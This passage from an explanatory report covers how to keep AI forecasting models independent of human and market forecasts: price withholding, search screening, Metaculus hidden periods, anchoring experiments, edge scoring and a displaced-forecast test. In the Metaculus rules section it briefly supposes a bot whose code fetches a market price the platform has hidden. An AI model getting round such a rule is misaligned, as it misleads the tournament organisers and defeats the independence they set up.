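An analyst who combines a model's forecast with such a crowd's will also give the model more weight than she intends. If everyone in the crowd has already moved 30% of the way towards the model's forecast and she averages the two forecasts equally, the model's real weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. She can't detect this from the crowd's forecast, which looks the same as one people made on their own.

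## Which procedures keep a model's forecast independent?

Keeping a human forecast away from a model is much easier than removing its influence afterwards, so the most dependable procedures come before the model answers. Later procedures can limit its influence if the model has already seen it, or measure how much the model relied on it.

### Withholding the number

Leaving the market price out of the prompt is simple, but the question's background text may still quote odds. An agent may also have a tool for looking up past prices, as one version of Murphy's BLF did, and the operator has to remove that tool.

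Keeping human forecasts out of a model's search results takes more work. Alur and colleagues blocked the domains of the largest prediction markets when they wanted blind forecasts. A longer blocklist could also cover bookmakers, smaller forecasting sites and newsletters that report odds. Allowing only a fixed set of news sources would be stricter, but it would also cut the model off from obscure documents that the crowd may have missed, which are a large part of the reason to consult the model.

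Neither kind of list removes a news article that quotes the price. A second model can check the search results for quoted prices before the forecaster sees them. The evidence on this kind of screening comes from tests on past events, where the leak to catch is news of the outcome rather than a price. When Alur and colleagues checked 502 search records by hand, they found that their screening model had caught 16 of the 25 that contained a leak and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 477. Murphy combined a screening model with date limits on searches and data tools, and also blocked pages that would give away the answer. An audit by another model still flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the results that got through.

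Quoted odds may be easier to spot than outcomes, since they usually appear as a percentage or a betting price near words such as "traders" or "bookmakers". The screening model could also blank out the number and keep the rest of the article. But both teams were screening for outcomes, so their error rates don't measure how well a model would screen out quoted odds.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a human forecast. A poll is evidence about voters, but a newspaper's election model turns polls into a probability, and "analysts expect a rate cut" is a forecast without a number. Blocking all of these would leave the AI with little to read. A workable rule is to remove explicit probabilities for the event and keep everything else. The blind forecast will still reflect some of the crowd's opinions, as would the forecast of any well-read person.

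Comparing blind forecasts with market prices can expose large leaks. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, blind forecasts were typically 23 points from the market price. If a supposedly blind system's forecasts are usually within a point or two of the price, even on questions priced between 20% and 80%, the system probably had access to the price.

Withholding the price made Alur and colleagues' system less accurate in the tests described earlier. This matters to someone who will read only the model's forecast, but an analyst who has the price can average it with that forecast and recover most or all of the lost accuracy.

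### Hidden periods on Metaculus

A forecasting platform can hide the community prediction from everyone when a question opens. Metaculus does this "for a while" so that the first few forecasts don't have too much influence on later ones. Users can also keep it hidden in their settings. The site's spot scores are based only on the forecast a user has in place at one moment. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this is normally when the community prediction appears, so a user can't improve a spot score by waiting to copy the crowd.

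Metaculus applied the same idea to bots in a 2024 tournament, opening each question to them for 24 hours and hiding the community prediction throughout. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* explains that this prevented copying. The professional forecasters also answered before the community prediction appeared, and Metaculus compared people and bots using only the forecasts in place when it appeared. By 2026, Metaculus was also hiding the professionals' forecasts from bots. Metaculus (2026) announced the summer tournament without stating whether it would also hide the community prediction, although some questions were to come from the main site, which publishes one.

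Enforcing independence depends partly on inspection. The spring 2026 rules of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* barred people from intervening in a bot's forecasts, required bots to post their reasoning, and required bot makers to let staff inspect their code. An inspector could look for code that fetches a market price from another site, which a bot could do even if Metaculus hid its community prediction.

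A hidden period protects only the forecasts that people make during it. Once the community prediction appears, users revise their forecasts after seeing it. Recent forecasts count for more in the community prediction, so over time it relies increasingly on forecasts from people who had already seen it. An analyst who wants the least influenced version can record it as soon as it appears, although that version will soon be out of date.

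People can still see models' forecasts even when the human forecast is hidden from the models. Metaculus's general competition rules, last changed in June 2025, let people use AI tools as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions. The community prediction excludes bot accounts by default, but it can still include forecasts from people who asked a chatbot first.

### Recording a blind forecast first

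If the model will see the human forecast, the operator should record the model's blind forecast first. The record should include the probability, the time, the exact prompt and the search results, so that someone else can check that the forecast was blind. The operator then reveals the human forecast, asks for a second answer, and keeps both answers on file.

The second answer can come from the same conversation or a new one, and the choice affects w. In the experiment described earlier, Gemma abandoned its first answer much less often when that answer was visible to it. A new run that receives the saved research but not the first probability will therefore probably follow the human forecast more closely. Either method is reasonable, but an operator who switches between them will get values of w that can't be compared.

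Reusing the research also avoids repeating the searching and reading, which usually make up most of an agent's work. But it prevents the model from looking for an explanation when the human forecast differs sharply from its own. An operator can allow further searches for this purpose once the blind forecast is recorded. Agents that keep notes between runs need a separate precaution, because the notes may contain last week's price when the agent makes this week's "blind" forecast.

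The analyst then combines the blind and human forecasts outside the model. Suppose that over 200 resolved questions the blind forecasts scored 0.16, the human forecasts scored 0.14, and the mean squared distance between them was 0.05. The formula given earlier for the best weight on the weaker forecast is ½ − gap / (2 × distance), which here is

½ − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.30

On a new question with a blind forecast of 60% and a human forecast of 30%, the aggregate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. Over the 200 questions, this weighting would have scored 0.1355, a small improvement on the crowd's 0.14. That score is slightly optimistic because the weight was fitted to the same questions, and a fairer test would fit it on some questions and score it on others. If the same market appears on several dates, all of those dates belong on the same side of the split because they share one outcome.

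The two forecasts should also be made at the same time. If the crowd's forecast is ten days older than the model's, the model will get credit for having newer information, and its weight will be too high whenever the analyst uses a live price. When few questions have resolved, a round weight chosen in advance is safer than a fitted one, as the earlier calculations of sampling error suggest.

Saving the exposed forecast, which the model makes after seeing human predictions, lets the analyst test whether the model combines forecasts better than a fixed formula. So far, GPT-4 and Claude 2 have done slightly worse than a simple average, while BLF may have done better. An analyst who saves both the independent and exposed forecasts can compare the exposed one with her own aggregate every few months and use whichever has been more accurate.

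### Sharing reasons without numbers

Another option is to show the model the human forecasters' comments, with the probabilities removed, after it has made its blind forecast. A model that missed a court ruling can then take the ruling into account without learning that the crowd's forecast is 30%. The Delphi method also shares forecasters' reasons, although it normally includes their numbers.

There is little direct evidence on which procedures keep a model's forecast independent. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a model reads the reasoning of several AI forecasters. Alur and colleagues ran ten agents separately on each of 498 ForecastBench questions and compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts.

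| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten forecasts and merges them | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| A model finds the disagreements, searches to settle them, and updates the forecast | 0.1125 |

Having a model read and merge the agents' forecasts was clearly worse than taking their mean. Alur and colleagues examined the merging model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. An argument that stands out in a set of ten often does so because one agent made a mistake.

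The version that searched did better, partly because of a safeguard. It looked up facts on which the agents disagreed, such as a base rate, and then rated its confidence that its new forecast improved on the plain mean of theirs. It used the new forecast only if that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean.

Its advantage over the mean was 0.0015, which could easily be noise. Two measurements of a single agent's score, which should have been the same, differed by 0.0017 (0.1182 and 0.1199). The comparison is not exact, because an average of ten agents varies less than a single agent's score. Murphy tried a similar method for BLF, in which a final model was given the reasoning from all the runs, but not their probabilities, and was allowed to search. This did worse than a simple mean in preliminary tests, for which Murphy gives no figures.

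These results favour the plain mean as the default for combining several runs of one system. They are weaker evidence about the value of human reasons, because the agents had similar training and search tools, and human forecasters may know things that no agent found. Comments can also reveal the human forecast. "This is basically certain" is close to a probability, and a thread with nine arguments for "yes" and one for "no" suggests which way the crowd leans. A screening model could reduce comments to factual claims with their sources, which would also let the forecaster check the claims.

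Showing the model the crowd's comments, even perfectly cleaned ones, gives it more evidence in common with the crowd. If the crowd has misread the court ruling, the model may now make the same mistake. An analyst should therefore record the second forecast alongside the blind one, and be more cautious about pushing the average of the second forecast and the human forecast away from 50%.

### Telling the model to ignore the number

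Leaving the human forecast in the prompt and telling the model to disregard it would be easier. Lou and Sun (2025) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, using questions from a prediction game, such as the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday. Each prompt contained a useful fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature, and a high or low prediction attributed to an expert from the game. They asked each question 30 times with each prediction.

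The experts' predictions pulled GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers strongly towards them. Instructions to ignore the prediction, reason step by step, state general principles first, or reflect on the answer produced no significant improvement. Only showing the high and low predictions together helped. GPT-4's new answer was then close to the one it had given without seeing them if that original answer lay between the two predictions, but still far from it otherwise. Simply averaging the two predictions could produce the same pattern, so showing both may not have made GPT-4's judgement any more independent.

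General warnings about anchoring don't seem to help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 ForecastBench questions. The anti-anchoring prompt worsened the average Brier score by only 0.001. It also made the forecasts more cautious, averaging 11.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the basic prompt. However, the researchers did not deliberately show the models a human forecast, so there may have been little anchoring to correct.

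In the same study, a prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made the average Brier score 0.030 worse, one of only two statistically significant effects among the 37 alternatives to the basic prompt. This is a reason to be careful with more ambitious instructions, such as telling a model to combine the market price with its own evidence by Bayes' rule. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

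Newer models adjust their estimates when told to disregard what they know, but not always by the right amount. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described everyday situations to several models and asked how likely a particular outcome was. In other runs, Jhang told the models that the outcome had happened, then instructed them to ignore this and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates in these runs than when they did not know the outcome. They seem to have overcorrected, although Jhang does not identify the cause. Leaving out the instruction raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of one Gemini setting by 0.9.

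An instruction to ignore a human forecast could therefore push the model's answer past its true blind forecast, and the analyst could not tell. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that found limits to simulated ignorance in forecasting, where a model must answer as if it did not know about events up to a certain date.

Jhang's main experiment tested whether models become less biased if they give several estimates. Averaging two or more guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. The models gave either one answer or five answers with weights, which Jhang averaged. Some prompts contained a number labelled as the output of a random-number generator. Jhang measured anchoring with a version of the anchor index described earlier.

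Asking for five estimates reduced the index for Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and asked for its probability, its answer was about 11 points lower with five estimates than with one. In a later experiment on probability problems with known answers, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2 to 3 points.

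Five estimates in one response also depend on one another, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Separate runs avoid this and have performed better. In the tests by Alur and colleagues, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs. But averaging does not reduce the influence of a human forecast that was included in every run.

### Correcting for shared evidence

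Some methods ask forecasters what they expect others to say, then use the answers to try to correct the average. One of these, Asa Palley and Jack Soll's pivoting method, deals with evidence that everyone shares. Each forecaster gives her own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's.

Suppose many forecasters have read the same poll, which points to 40%. Each also has private evidence, which points to 60% on average. They give the poll and their private evidence equal weight, so their forecasts average 50%. One forecaster, whose own forecast is 50%, tries to predict the others' average. She knows they have all read the poll, but she can't see their private evidence, so she guesses that it points to 50%, her own best estimate. She therefore predicts an average of (40% + 50%) / 2 = 45%.

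The forecasts average 50% and the predictions average 45%. The gap shows that the private evidence points higher than the poll, which the simple average has in effect counted once for every forecaster. Pivoting adds the gap to the average:

50% + (50% − 45%) = 55%

With a lot of reliable private evidence, the right answer would be close to 60%, so the adjustment moves the forecast about halfway there. It also magnifies noise. If the two averages have independent random errors of 2 points each, the pivoted forecast has an error of about 4.5 points.

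Drazen Prelec's surprisingly popular method works on answers instead of probabilities. It chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 wrongly say yes. Those 65 expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% will say no. Since 35% say no, the method chooses "no", the correct answer.

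The method works because people who know the answer can also predict the mistake others will make. That is less likely to hold for an election next year, since nobody knows the result yet. The method also produces an answer rather than a probability, so an analyst would have to adapt it before combining its output with other forecasts.

Neither method has an established record with language models that forecast real events. Both would be easy to try, since they only require asking an extra question. But several runs of one model that read the same articles have almost no private evidence, so the gap between their forecasts and their predictions would be mostly noise. A better test would use systems with different search tools and sources.

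An operator could also ask the model to predict the human forecast before revealing it, because afterwards the model would only be repeating the number. Suppose the model's blind forecast is 60% and it expects the crowd to say 45%. If the crowd does say 45%, the model may have found something the crowd missed. If the crowd says 30%, the model has misjudged what people know or how they read the evidence, which is a reason to trust the crowd more. Whether such predictions would improve the weights given to the two forecasts is an open question.

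### Showing the market and scoring the edge

As mentioned earlier, Paleka and colleagues propose almost the opposite, which is to show the model the market price and score how much its forecast improves on that price. The simplest measure, often called the edge, is the price's Brier score minus the model's, so a model that copies the price scores zero.

Suppose the price is 30% and the model forecasts 40%. If the event happens, the edge is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. If it does not, the edge is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. The average edge is zero when the true chance is 35%, so moving to 40% gives a positive edge on average only if the true chance is more than halfway from the price to the model's forecast.

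*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* points out a flaw in using the edge to rank models. If every model answers the same questions, the price's score is the same for all of them, so ranking by edge gives the same order as ranking by the models' own scores. The paper demonstrates this with 130 model set-ups from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The price scored 0.069, better than any of them, so every edge was negative. The ranking was meant to reward information beyond the price but mostly rewarded closeness to it. Of the top 15 set-ups, 14 had the price in their prompts, including the first-placed one, a version of GPT-4o.

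The edge is still useful because an edge of zero means that a forecaster does no better than copying. A ranking by ordinary Brier score does not show which forecasters do better than copying.

If models can choose their questions, ranking the models by edge changes their order, but it rewards looking for out-of-date prices. That may be a useful skill for a trader, but it is a poor guide to a model's judgement on questions that someone else has chosen.

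The edge can also reject a forecast that is worth having. On the liquid markets studied by Alur and colleagues, the system's edge was −0.015, yet giving it a third of the weight improved on the price by about 0.005. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore score the combination. With a fixed weight k on the model,

improvement over the price = k × edge + k(1 − k) × mean squared distance from the price

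A model that copies the price scores zero. If a model's departures from the price are pure noise, its edge is minus its mean squared distance from the price, and the formula gives a loss of k² times that distance. A model that is less accurate than the market can still score above zero if it has separate information, as the system did here.

The measure from *Frontier LLMs* described earlier has a similar purpose. By this measure, models added about 0.1% to the probability of the actual outcome, while superforecasters added about 9%. But the measure was far too noisy to rank individual models. When *Frontier LLMs* split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

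A forecaster can also rank highly by luck. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. If it assumes that one party will win the presidential election, its disagreements with the market will tend to be right or wrong together. That assumption has about an even chance of being right, and if it is, the forecaster could rank first because of one guess. Testing from several start dates makes a single guess less likely to have this effect.

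A model's edge over the market can't be measured on a question that has no market. A benchmark can compare the model with a base rate instead, but this is usually much easier to beat. Alur and colleagues warn that scores earned with the price in the prompt can be a poor guide to how models will perform where no price exists. A developer who always tests with the price could build a system that interprets markets well but does poor research of its own.

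### The displaced-forecast test

An operator can measure how much a model relies on a human forecast by randomly raising or lowering the forecast it shows the model. Because these changes are unrelated to the event, any systematic difference in the model's answers must come from them.

Suppose the human forecast is 30% and the model's blind forecast is 60%. The operator saves the model's research and starts 20 new runs from it. Ten, chosen at random, show a human forecast of 15%, and the other ten show 45%. Nothing else in the prompt differs, and the model can't search for the real figure. The answers average 33% in the first group and 51% in the second, so

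w = (51 − 33) / (45 − 15) = 0.6

Lou and Sun used the same formula to measure anchoring and got an average of about 0.45 for GPT-4. Unlike the usual calculation of w, this formula does not need the blind forecast, so it works even when the blind and human forecasts are equal. It also doesn't count the effect of thinking again as an effect of the number, because both groups think again.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary. In Murphy's tests, the standard deviation between runs of the same question was about 9 points for one version of the agent and 3 for another. With ten runs in each group, the standard error of w would be about 0.13 for the first version and 0.04 for the second. To estimate an average w, it is better to spread the runs over many questions. If w is similar across questions, one run in each group on 50 questions gives a standard error of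 about 0.06, even with the more variable agent.

The operator can't move a forecast 15 points both up and down when it is close to 0% or 100%, as many market prices are. They can halve and double the odds instead. A forecast of 4%, which is odds of 1 to 24, becomes about 2% or 8%. The formula for w then uses the logarithms of the odds rather than percentages.

The operator also needs to know whether the model's answers are better than the human forecast it was shown, so she runs the model with the real figure of 30%. With w at 0.6, the model should answer about 42%.

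| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Exposed to the real figure | 42% | 0.336 | 0.176 |
| Copied from the human forecast | 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |

A single question reveals very little, because the exposed forecast beats the copying baseline if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. The comparison becomes informative over a few hundred resolved questions. If the exposed forecasts score better than copying, the model is adding something to the human number. If they score worse, its departures from that number are reducing accuracy, and the operator should give the blind forecasts a smaller weight outside the model. If w is close to 1, the two scores will be nearly the same, and only the blind forecasts can show whether the model has any useful information.

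To help separate anchoring from a reasonable response to evidence, a third group of runs can show the same two figures but truthfully describe them as random. Jhang similarly gave models identical numbers that came either from a random-number generator or from a "reliable reference source". A model with a w of 0.6 for the human forecast and close to 0 for the random number is responding to the source. If w is 0.6 for both, the label makes no difference, and the model would probably follow a bad human forecast just as closely.

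A test that reuses saved research measures only how seeing a price affects the agent's final judgement. In normal use, a surprising price might also lead the agent to search for an explanation, and that search could change its answer. An operator can repeat the test with search switched on, but must then prevent the agent from finding the real price.

The displaced figures are false, and if w is 0.6, a 15-point displacement shifts the model's answer by 9 points. The shifts from high and low figures cancel on average, but someone who reads a single forecast still sees a shifted answer. The operator should therefore finish and lock the real forecasts before running the test, and run it under a separate account that can't write to the forecast database. Every test run needs a label so that the aggregation program can detect and reject it.

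The false figure can also spread by less obvious routes, which need closing too. An agent with long-term memory could store "the market is at 45%" and use it the following week. A shared cache could pass the figure to another agent, and a developer could accidentally include it when training a later model on old transcripts. A bot that automatically posts its reasoning on Metaculus would publish the figure to human forecasters, who might use it in their own forecasts and so affect the crowd forecast that the next model sees.
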